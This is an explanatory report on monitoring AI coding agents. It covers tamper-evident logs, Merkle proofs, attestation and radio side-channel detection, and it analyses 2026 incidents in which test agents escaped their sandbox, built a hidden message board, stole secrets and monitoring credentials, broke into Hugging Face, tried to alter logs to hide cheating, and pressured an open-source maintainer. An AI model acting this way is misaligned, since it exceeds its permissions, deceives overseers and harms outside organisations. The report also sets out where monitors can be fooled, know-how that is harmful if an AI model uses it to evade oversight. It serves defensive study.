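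They considered a 15-millisecond delay safe because the fastest known way to delete log records took a few hundred milliseconds. That margin now looks much smaller. Mishra and Sekar ran the publicly available exploits for three recent Linux flaws, and all of them gained administrator rights within 15 milliseconds. HARDLOG's immediate protection of critical events should still preserve much of the audit trail, but a system that relies only on a brief delay needs to reduce it further.

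Mishra and Sekar also found a weakness in eAudit, which passes records on only when a core's buffer is full. The buffer fills quickly on a busy machine but slowly on a quiet one, as an agent's host often is. A core that produces 50 records a second needs two seconds to fill a buffer of 100, and the researchers measured delays of several seconds.

WinSeal empties the buffers on time regardless of load. It sends records over an encrypted connection to a remote server, where hosts can add records but can't change or remove them. Its tamper window was between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds in tests and always stayed below 10, on ordinary hardware with an unmodified Linux kernel. The slowdown was 9.5%, or 15% with tags as well. Those tests kept every core busy with system calls, so WinSeal would probably slow a coding agent less.

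According to the WinSeal paper, fast transfer is usually enough for a server with a reliable connection. But if a laptop's connection drops for even a second, records pile up where an intruder can reach them, and the tags become the main protection. A system that uses both fast transfer and tags can hide the next starting key inside a record of the current batch. That record reaches the remote server within a few milliseconds, where the intruder can't get to it.

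### Merkle-tree logs

Chained tags suit an analyser that holds the starting key and reads the log in order. An outside auditor may lack both the key and the time to read the whole log, and may distrust whoever stores it, such as a cloud provider or the company under investigation. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach require the log's operator to prove on demand that a particular event is still in the log and that today's log is consistent with what auditors received earlier.

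They use a tree of hashes, known as a Merkle tree. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the idea with four records. Let *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub> be the hashes of the records. The log hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results into a single value, the tree head *R*:

$$A = H(h_1 \Vert h_2), \qquad B = H(h_3 \Vert h_4), \qquad R = H(A \Vert B)$$

An auditor who has saved *R* wants proof that record 3 is in the log. The operator sends the record with *h*<sub>4</sub> and *A*. The auditor hashes the record to get *h*<sub>3</sub>, combines *h*<sub>3</sub> with *h*<sub>4</sub> to get *B*, and combines *A* with *B*. If the result matches the saved *R*, the record is the original. The operator has sent two hashes instead of the whole log. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains that a proof for a log of *N* records needs about log<sub>2</sub> *N* hashes.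 The server's 1.7 billion records from one day would need 31 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte.

The second proof works similarly. When the log had only two records, its head was *A*. The operator now sends *B*, and the auditor checks that *A* and *B* together give *R*. If they do, the first two records have not changed since the auditor saved *A*.

The proofs reveal tampering only if someone outside has saved an earlier tree head. Otherwise an intruder can alter a record, rebuild the whole tree and produce valid proofs from it. Auditors should also compare heads with each other, because a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show different auditors different versions.

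Crosby and Wallach measured more than 1,750 new events and more than 8,000 audits a second. The rate for new events is too slow to log 20,000 system calls a second, although the figures date from 2009. An operator could put 100 records under each leaf of the tree, which would need only 200 new leaves a second. Proving one record would then mean handing over the other 99 or at least their hashes.

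### How agent systems use these logs

Recent systems apply the same techniques to an agent's tool calls, which are far less frequent than system calls. Nian and colleagues rank logs in four levels: no protection, append-only, linked by hashes, and signed. Outsiders can check a signature with a public key without being able to forge one, whereas anyone who can check an entry protected by the chained tags described above can also fake it.

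One example is Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the company's rules and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. It writes a signed record of the tool, its arguments, the output and the decision, and uses hashes to link each record to the previous one. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 1% of calls were delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. These figures include the rule check, so the tamper protection alone must take less time. A model usually needs at least a second to respond, so a developer wouldn't notice the delay.

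Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence comes from their own tools, and that they have not yet run a complete audit on one deployed system. They also say that Aegis can't recover missing logs and would depend on outside evidence. Signatures also don't stop an intruder who steals the signing key. If the host keeps one fixed key, the intruder could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again.

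*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) covers agents that people run on their own computers, where no provider keeps a central log. In its system, PunkGo, agents submit their actions to what Zhang calls a kernel, which is an ordinary program and not part of the operating system. The kernel checks each action against the agent's permissions and budget, then adds it to a Merkle-tree log.

PunkGo took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions a second, which is fast enough for tool calls but far too slow for system calls. With 10,000 entries in the log, a proof was 448 bytes. Producing it took 19 milliseconds because the prototype first loads every hash in the log, which also forced Zhang to abandon a test with 100,000 entries. In a tampering test, Zhang altered the third of five entries directly in the database, and that entry's proof failed as intended.

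PunkGo's threat model covers only agents without administrator rights. Zhang says that someone with those rights could stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree. Publishing the tree heads somewhere else would expose this, but Zhang leaves that for future work.

A bigger weakness for monitoring is that PunkGo relies on the agent to report its own actions. The coding agent runs a test itself, then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks that the hashes have the right format but not that they refer to anything real. An agent could therefore invent a successful test run and get a tamper-evident record of it, or run a command without submitting it and leave no entry. PunkGo also omits rejected actions, although repeated attempts to get past a restriction are among the first things an analyst would look for. A host sensor could supply the missing information,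 so the two logs would be much more useful together.

### What remote attestation proves

If the sensor itself sends false data, the analyser needs evidence about the software on the host. Remote attestation provides some, usually using a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module.

1. When the server starts, its first piece of built-in software hashes the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on through the boot loader and the kernel. The operator can include the sensor.
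2. Each hash *h* goes to the chip, which mixes it into a register: *r*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *h*). Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears it.
3. The analyser sends the server a new random number.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with that number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
5. The analyser checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. It then checks the random number, which rules out an old answer, and compares the register with the value that approved software would produce.

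A correct answer shows that the server loaded the approved kernel and sensor in the approved order, but not what happened to them afterwards. Suppose the server starts at 08:00, and at 11:00 an intruder exploits a flaw in the approved kernel and changes its code in memory. Nothing new has loaded, so at 14:00 the chip signs the same value as before, even though the sensor's records may now be false.

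Linux can extend the measurements to programs and files that load later. This works for a machine that does one fixed job, because the operator can list everything it should run. But a coding agent constantly writes new scripts, so their hashes won't be on the list. Measuring the kernel, the sensor and the harness seems more practical, though each harness update will need a new approved value.

Attestation is most useful at the start of a log. Mishra and Sekar have to assume that no intruder has administrator rights when logging begins. An attestation made right after a restart is good evidence that this is true. The attestation would also reveal an intruder who had replaced the kernel file on disk to survive the restart.

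Some processors also offer a trusted execution environment, which runs a program in memory that the operating system cannot read. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of hardware for tamper-evident auditing of an operating system, and Zhang proposes it, together with attestation, as PunkGo's eventual defence against administrators. It can keep the log's keys from an intruder who controls the kernel. But the events still come from that kernel, so the protected program may tag false ones.

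### Records that the host doesn't produce

Only evidence from outside the host can really test whether a record was true. As the network switch example showed, even a crude traffic count can expose false host reports that are otherwise perfect. Logs from the services an agent uses are more detailed.

Suppose the coding agent merges its fix into a repository on a hosting service. The host should have a record of the process and the connection, and the service should have a record of the merge, including the time, account and change. If the service recorded a merge but the host recorded no matching connection, either the host's telemetry is incomplete or somebody used the agent's access token from another machine. The source address in the service's log may show which. If the host recorded a connection but the service recorded no merge, the request probably failed, and the agent was wrong if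 it reported success.

For this comparison, each agent needs its own token. If all 200 agents share an account and together make 40 merges an hour, a merge happens every 90 seconds on average, and small clock errors can make it hard to tell which agent made it. The token shouldn't allow the agent to delete the service's log, or the two records would no longer be independent.

The model's provider may also have records to compare with the harness's log, since every tool call begins as a response from the model. If the provider's log has 41 tool calls for a session and the harness's log has 40, one has gone missing on the host. The company can make this check only if the provider keeps such records and shares them, and can't make it for a model that runs on the company's own machines.

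Ahmad and colleagues note that a company's network monitors can't protect a computer on somebody's home network, whereas a service's log works wherever the agent runs. Neither helps much with an action that stays on the machine.

### Listening to the hardware

An action inside the computer still affects the radio waves its hardware gives off. Gan and colleagues built ClawGuard, a radio monitor that places two receivers about two centimetres from the computer. The equipment costs about $1,500 and needs no software on the host.

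ClawGuard tries to recognise skills, which are tool calls that last several seconds, such as analysing a database or compressing old logs. It cuts the recording of each skill into overlapping half-second pieces and computes 320 measurements for each piece. After it corrects for temperature and for differences between recording sessions, a set of 500 decision trees labels each piece as background, normal or attack. These labels then determine the verdict on the whole recording. Dividing the recording matters because a long, harmless action would otherwise mask a brief malicious one.

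The main collection has 12,232 records of 16 ordinary skills and 22 attacks. On a test set of 11,800 records, ClawGuard achieved a perfect detection rate with 1.16% false alarms. This is impressive for a monitor with no access to the host, but there are good reasons to be cautious about it.

The most serious weakness is that the main result depends partly on something a compromised host controls. Gan and colleagues originally tuned one receiver to 1.8 GHz, expecting to pick up the processor's power use. When they later surveyed frequencies from 1 MHz to 3 GHz, they found that this signal partly reflected the processor's governor, the software that changes the clock speed as the workload rises and falls. Their detector relied heavily on that part of the spectrum, and an intruder with administrator rights can change the governor's settings.

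To their credit, the researchers repeated the work at 80 and 800 MHz, which the survey suggested were sounder choices.

| Frequencies | Attacks caught | Background or normal records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 GHz and 105 MHz | 100% | 1.16% |
| 80 MHz and 800 MHz | 90.3% | 30% |

Gan and colleagues describe false alarms as the safer kind of error, but 30% is far too many for an operator to check. The second test was also easier in one respect, because it included only the 14 kinds of attack that remained after filtering, and the session recorded an idle machine but none of the ordinary skills. An idle machine should be easier to tell from an attack than a busy one. Even at the original frequencies, a test on a smaller set of recordings caught only 83% to 86% of attacks.

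The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of alarms that are false, as with any detector. If one record in 10,000 comes from a hijacked agent, the better of the two results would give about 116 false alarms for each real one, and the second pair of frequencies would give about 3,300.

Besides spotting attacks, ClawGuard's full design would work out which skills the agent ran, and in what order, and compare them with the intended workflow. Gan and colleagues have not tested this comparison at scale. Their other results suggest it would be difficult, because comparing sequences can't be reliable if most of the steps are misidentified. The detector's F1 score was 0.894 when it had three skills to choose from, but only 0.146 when it had 16.

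ClawGuard also needs a trusted copy of the intended workflow, sent by a route that the host can't alter. An agent with a fixed routine could have one, but a coding agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so nobody can write down its workflow in advance. The provider's log of tool calls could serve as a running copy. But if hidden text on a web page had misled the model, the malicious call would be in that log too, so the radio signal would match the log and the check would pass.

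ClawGuard has to train on examples of attacks, so it may not recognise unfamiliar ones. Gan and colleagues tried methods that learn only from normal recordings, but these did little better than chance because ordinary skills vary so much. ClawGuard's measurements also contained about 18 times as much information about the recording session as about the skill. This is why the corrections matter, and the detector may need recalibrating for a different computer, or for the same one on another day. Most servers would be harder still to monitor, because a receiver beside a machine with twenty virtual hosts would pick up all of them at once.

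Radio monitoring makes more sense as a second check, used only when a service's log disagrees with the host's. Suppose one in 20 of these disagreements is due to an attack. If the radio's errors are independent of the disagreement, about 82% of alarms would be real with the original frequencies, but only about 14% with the second pair. Even in this role, the method needs the accuracy of the first result without its dependence on the governor.

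## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about monitoring?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Monitoring tools at both companies raised alerts, and both companies have since published accounts detailed enough to examine what went wrong at each alert. Monitoring can fail at three stages. Sensing fails when no useful record reaches the analyser. Interpretation fails when the analyser or a person misreads the records. Escalation fails when somebody reads them correctly but the people who could stop the agent don't act. Escalation failed most often in this incident, although OpenAI also had a serious blind spot.

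### OpenAI's alerts

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. Warning signs had appeared two months earlier, during previous training runs. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages, and the server gradually became a message board. By late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

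According to the technical report that OpenAI published alongside that post, agents gained administrator rights on the package server on 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services that answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop.

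On 27 June the sensors worked and the responders interpreted much of the activity correctly, although they apparently missed the new administrator accounts. They failed to escalate it properly. The escalation decision is easier to understand if the staff expected port sweeps, which would be common in the baseline for a hacking test. A fixed rule against using a shared server to reach other machines would have been more useful than a baseline, because an agent taking this test had no legitimate reason to do so, however often it did.

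The next alert came on 5 July, nine days after the takeover, when the agents had sent the package server so much traffic that it stopped working. Investigators found an unauthorised user, add-ons that could run commands and changes to the server's settings. An outage is a poor way to detect an intrusion, because agents that sent less traffic might have kept their access for much longer.

This time OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The responders had correctly recognised an administrator-level compromise, but the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. Staff had already come across the board twice, in late May and on 27 June. OpenAI misinterpreted the incident on 5 July partly because these findings hadn't reached the people leading the response.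 The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and set up a new message board the same day.

OpenAI's timeline contains no further alert until 19 July, although the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had monitors that checked a model's reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these evaluations, so they could not have flagged the break-in. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the announcement with its own agents.

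The alert on 19 July concerned unusual calls to the service that manages accounts and permissions. The agents did a lot of damage between the alert and the response:

| Time (UTC) | Event on 19 July |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool reports unusual identity-related calls |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a host outside their container |
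| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

The alert came 2 hours and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets, early enough to help, but the response took 5 hours and 34 minutes to stop the runs. During that time, the agents gained sensor credentials and full control of a host, which could have undermined the monitoring. Full control would let an agent stop or alter a kernel sensor on that host, and the credentials might, depending on their permissions, let somebody send false records. OpenAI doesn't describe any use of those credentials.

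On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside company. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The match was strong evidence because the two companies had kept their records separately.

OpenAI's three alerts were about network traffic, a broken service and calls to an identity service, not the files an agent opened or the processes it started. Host records could still have helped, because a kernel sensor might have caught the agents' takeover of a host. But the alerts show that an operator can't rely on host events alone.

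OpenAI also looked for tampering and found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received. This is encouraging for designs that keep logs out of the agent's reach, but the result, like the figures in the system cards, covers only the attempts that somebody found.

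### What Hugging Face detected

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security telemetry. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correlating several of these signals exposed the break-in. Hugging Face later published a much longer timeline, on 27 July. As the security company Anzenna describes that timeline, the signals came from live analysis of running programs, Hugging Face's central log system and other tools. Each was ambiguous, but together they formed "a coherent attack signal."

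The system then failed to raise the alert's priority, so nobody on call was paged. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a different explanation, that the signals were not correlated during the attack. Hugging Face's own statement supports Anzenna's account. If that is right, the analyser made the difficult judgement correctly and escalation failed, much as it had at OpenAI on 27 June. Most of the activity inside Hugging Face happened over a weekend, when an alert that pages nobody is likely to go unanswered longest. Hugging Face has since changed its system to page somebody within minutes of a serious alert, on any day of the week.

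Anzenna points out that Hugging Face doesn't give the time of the alert, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long the missing page delayed the response. The first confirmed theft of data from one of Hugging Face's machines was at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. The agents therefore had about two and a half days inside, an unknown part of which came after the alert.

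Hugging Face's analysts had to pick the attack out of a great deal of other activity. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes their account of having to "correlate thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agents tried new approaches. The recovered log contains 7,677 actions by the agents on 11 July, the busiest day. At the earlier rate of 20,000 events a second, a single server would produce roughly 225,000 events that day for each of those actions. This is a loose comparison because one action can cause many events and the agents' actions affected many machines, but it gives an idea of how rare the relevant records could be.

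Most of the agents' attempts failed, which made the successful ones harder to find. But the failures could also have helped detect the agents early. A sensor that records only successful operations, as Agent-Warden does for files, would produce less noise but would discard these warnings. According to SANS, a security training organisation, each of the agents' early probes looked too minor to pass the threshold for escalation. The total number of refused requests from one source over a day might have passed it.

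Searching the records for suspicious text was less effective. The agents had compressed and encrypted much of the data they took, so Hugging Face's first scan of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. Anzenna instead recommends alarms based on actions, such as a server's credentials appearing at an outside address or somebody creating a container with full access to its host. Both would be visible whatever the traffic contained. noze reports that the agents sent commands through well-known public services, so a check for unfamiliar addresses might have missed their communications.

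### An incomplete and misleading record

Investigators reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face largely from the agents' own logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the agents had taken over a server belonging to another company's customer and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs from that server while it was trying to stop the agents. Its analysts then matched the logged actions with records from their own systems.

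The result covers about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 groups, between 9 and 13 July. Anzenna calculates that 4,914 of these actions took place on the first two days, before the agents had touched Hugging Face's systems, so only about 12,700 were chances for Hugging Face to detect the agents.

The record has gaps. Hugging Face retrieved only some of the logs and could decipher most, but not all, of the encrypted data. Agents that worked by another route may not appear in the logs at all. OpenAI's report describes weeks of activity on its own network outside the period the logs cover, as well as requests that agents relayed through other services. Hugging Face was lucky to get these logs, since a defender usually can't read files on the attacker's machine.

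The logs also came from a machine that the agents controlled. The entries that Hugging Face matched with its own records are fairly reliable, because the agents would have had to falsify both. An entry that appears only in the agents' log is no more reliable than any other report an agent makes about its own work.

Hugging Face says that its analysis separated real damage from decoy activity. According to SANS, the more than 17,000 events were mixed with the agents' running commentary and with code from security tests that looked like rootkits. The agents had produced a lot of false evidence without meaning to, although the word "decoy" suggests a deliberate trick. An analyser can handle accidental false evidence in much the same way as deliberate false data, by looking for effects. If a file resembles a rootkit, process records can show whether any program ever ran it.

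Language models did most of this sorting. Hugging Face says they did in hours what would usually take days. The company first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safety systems blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The analysts then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Operators who rely on a hosted model for analysis should check before an incident whether it can be used on malicious records.

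The disclosure gives no error rate for the models' separation of damage from decoys, so it is hard to know how much real activity they dismissed as decoys. ITWeb's *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy* reports that outside investigators from METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and concluded that nobody yet knows how to understand a large group of cooperating agents well.

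SANS advises responders to rebuild machines from clean copies instead of reconstructing an attack path that may be partly false. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines. A rebuild removes an intruder even if the records are wrong, but it can't show which data the intruder took, so the company still needed the investigation.

### How long discovery took

In the published cases, some companies give the date they discovered the incident, but others give only the date they announced it, which may be much later.

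| Case | First known action | Discovery or announcement | Interval | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board on OpenAI's package server | 12 May | Noticed in late May | About two weeks | Observation by an internal team |
| Takeover of the package server | 26 June | Recognised on 5 July | Nine days | An outage, despite a port-sweep alert on 27 June |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, as found by Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | At most two and a half days | Correlated security telemetry |
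| The same break-in, as found by OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days | Stolen credentials, matched with Hugging Face's records |
| Forged administrator credentials at OpenAI | 13 July | 19 July | Six days | Unusual identity-related calls |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | August | About two months, but accounts differ | Unclear |
| Three breaches in Anthropic's evaluations | From April | Announced on 30 July | Up to four months | Unclear |
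| Breaches in a test of Google's Gemini | May | Announced on 18 September | About four months | Unclear |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Reported by 25 September | At most five days | Unclear |

The Medicare case shows how uncertain these intervals can be. By one account, an OpenAI agent entered the portal in June and OpenAI learned of it in August. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* says OpenAI notified the Australian authorities on 10 September, three months after it detected the activity, which would put detection in June. Monitoring was slow if the first account is right, but under the second, OpenAI may have detected the access quickly and then waited three months to report it.

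Anadolu Agency dates Anthropic's breaches back to April, up to four months before the announcement. They could have been discovered at any point in between. Press Trust of India's dates for the OpenAI training run also put an upper limit on how long discovery took, but they don't show what the monitors did.

Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, has listed 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to a public announcement was 70 days. Fewer than a quarter of the companies fully explained the root cause. The 70-day figure overstates the detection delay because it includes an unknown amount of time for investigation, repairs and legal advice.

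The affected organisations often detected nothing. In October, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, warned that agents being tested by AI developers had read business records at Indian organisations. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* reports that none of those organisations noticed the access. They learned of it from the developers, who had found it in internal reviews. Even if a company monitors every agent on its own hosts, someone else's agent could still read its files through an exposed account.

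Sometimes a person is the first to notice an agent's misbehaviour. ITWeb reports that an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet in ten of more than 100 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. In one of the ten, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer had only the proposed change to go on, with no telemetry from the agent's host, but recognised the problem and refused the code.

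Operators can't always repair the damage after they discover it, either. AI Central reports that OpenAI's agents posted 53 user images on public websites without the company's knowledge. OpenAI can't notify the affected users, because its systems can't link the images to the accounts that uploaded them. A label like AgentLoupe's, which connects each file to the request behind it, could in principle preserve that link.

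Published cases are probably a small and unusual sample. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* raises the possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic have tens of thousands of such cases to investigate. That figure is too vague to rely on, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed the 59 incidents on Manifold's list.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new monitoring addresses most of the failures in July. The company is setting a minimum level of monitoring for all its research systems, covering networks, account permissions and the services that manage its servers. It is also adding host sensors that look for unusual workloads and attempts to gain higher privileges. If an agent takes over a host again, these sensors might record the attempt, provided the record leaves the machine before the agent controls the kernel.

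OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the GPT-6 Astra class, it requires monitoring for any tool use. These requirements close the gap that left the July evaluations without these monitors.

Escalation rules have changed the most. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, responders would probably have paused the evaluation after the port sweep of 27 June, because they knew the activity was real.

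The two periods add up to an hour, which on 19 July would have ended at 13:03, counting from the alert, well before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. Other attacks move faster. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a case from Microsoft in which an AI agent went from searching for exposed credentials to extracting secrets in five minutes. At Hugging Face, one stolen credential gave the agents control of two groups of servers within a second, according to Anzenna. Nobody can answer a page quickly enough to stop that. OpenAI is working on tools that stop an evaluation if nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

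OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are fake resources that no legitimate task needs. One on the company server might be a private key that opens nothing. SANS argues that agents can't easily tell such decoys from real credentials. Any use of the key is strong evidence of trouble, so a tripwire should produce far fewer false alarms than a baseline, but it will miss an agent that never touches it.

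OpenAI has tested some of its monitors on the July incident only after it happened. One is auto-review, a system in its coding product in which a second model checks tool calls that need higher permissions. In preliminary experiments on a set of the agents' transcripts, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. OpenAI also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

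Both results are plausible, but neither shows how well the monitors would work on a new incident. The investigators chose transcripts they already knew contained dangerous actions, so the auto-review test measures missed actions but not false alarms, and a monitor that flagged every tool call would have passed. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitors that searched its old transcripts, so they would probably do better on that attack than on a new one. It isn't clear how much of that improvement the deployed system shares.

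An earlier page might not have been enough either. Staff let the run continue after the port-sweep alert two weeks before the break-in. The estimate of "more than a day" therefore holds only if staff would have acted on the page, which depends on the new escalation rules as much as on the monitor.

A stronger test would fix the monitor's settings in advance, then run it on incidents its developers had not studied and on a large sample of harmless work. The training run of 20 September could be one such incident if OpenAI published the times of the first action, the first alert and the order to stop.

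### Commercial products and automatic blocking

Security companies quickly claimed that their products would have helped. Elastic, which sells host monitoring and log analysis, matches each stage of the Hugging Face attack with detection rules that its customers can switch on, and says its existing rules already look for these types of behaviour. The rules are a reasonable starting point for an operator, especially as many of the agents' actions would also be suspicious if a person took them. But the matching was also done in hindsight, and it doesn't show that the rules would have raised an alarm in time, or how many alarms they raise on harmless work.

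CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Sysdig were also selling host-based monitoring for AI agents in autumn 2026. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check the findings of its investigation, which is evidence that it can analyse an attack afterwards, but not that its product detects attacks well. The claims of all four companies need the same independent test. A tester could run the products side by side on servers where coding agents do ordinary work, stage attacks that the vendors have not seen, and report the missed attacks, the false alarms and the time to each alert. The tester could also check whether anyone acts on each alert, because at Hugging Face the alert paged nobody, and at OpenAI the responders investigated the port sweep but let the test continue.

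Few organisations let a monitor act without human involvement. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 professionals, 11% said they automatically block an agent that strays. Caution makes sense if the monitor produces many false alarms. If every alarm stopped an agent, the analyser in the earlier example would interrupt harmless work 1,000 times a day.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the monitor responds, though. Pausing a coding agent while somebody checks its last command might delay the developer by ten minutes, but shutting it down halfway through a database change could damage the data. An operator could start with automatic pauses for the few alarms that are almost never false, such as the use of a fake key, and have people decide how to respond to the rest.
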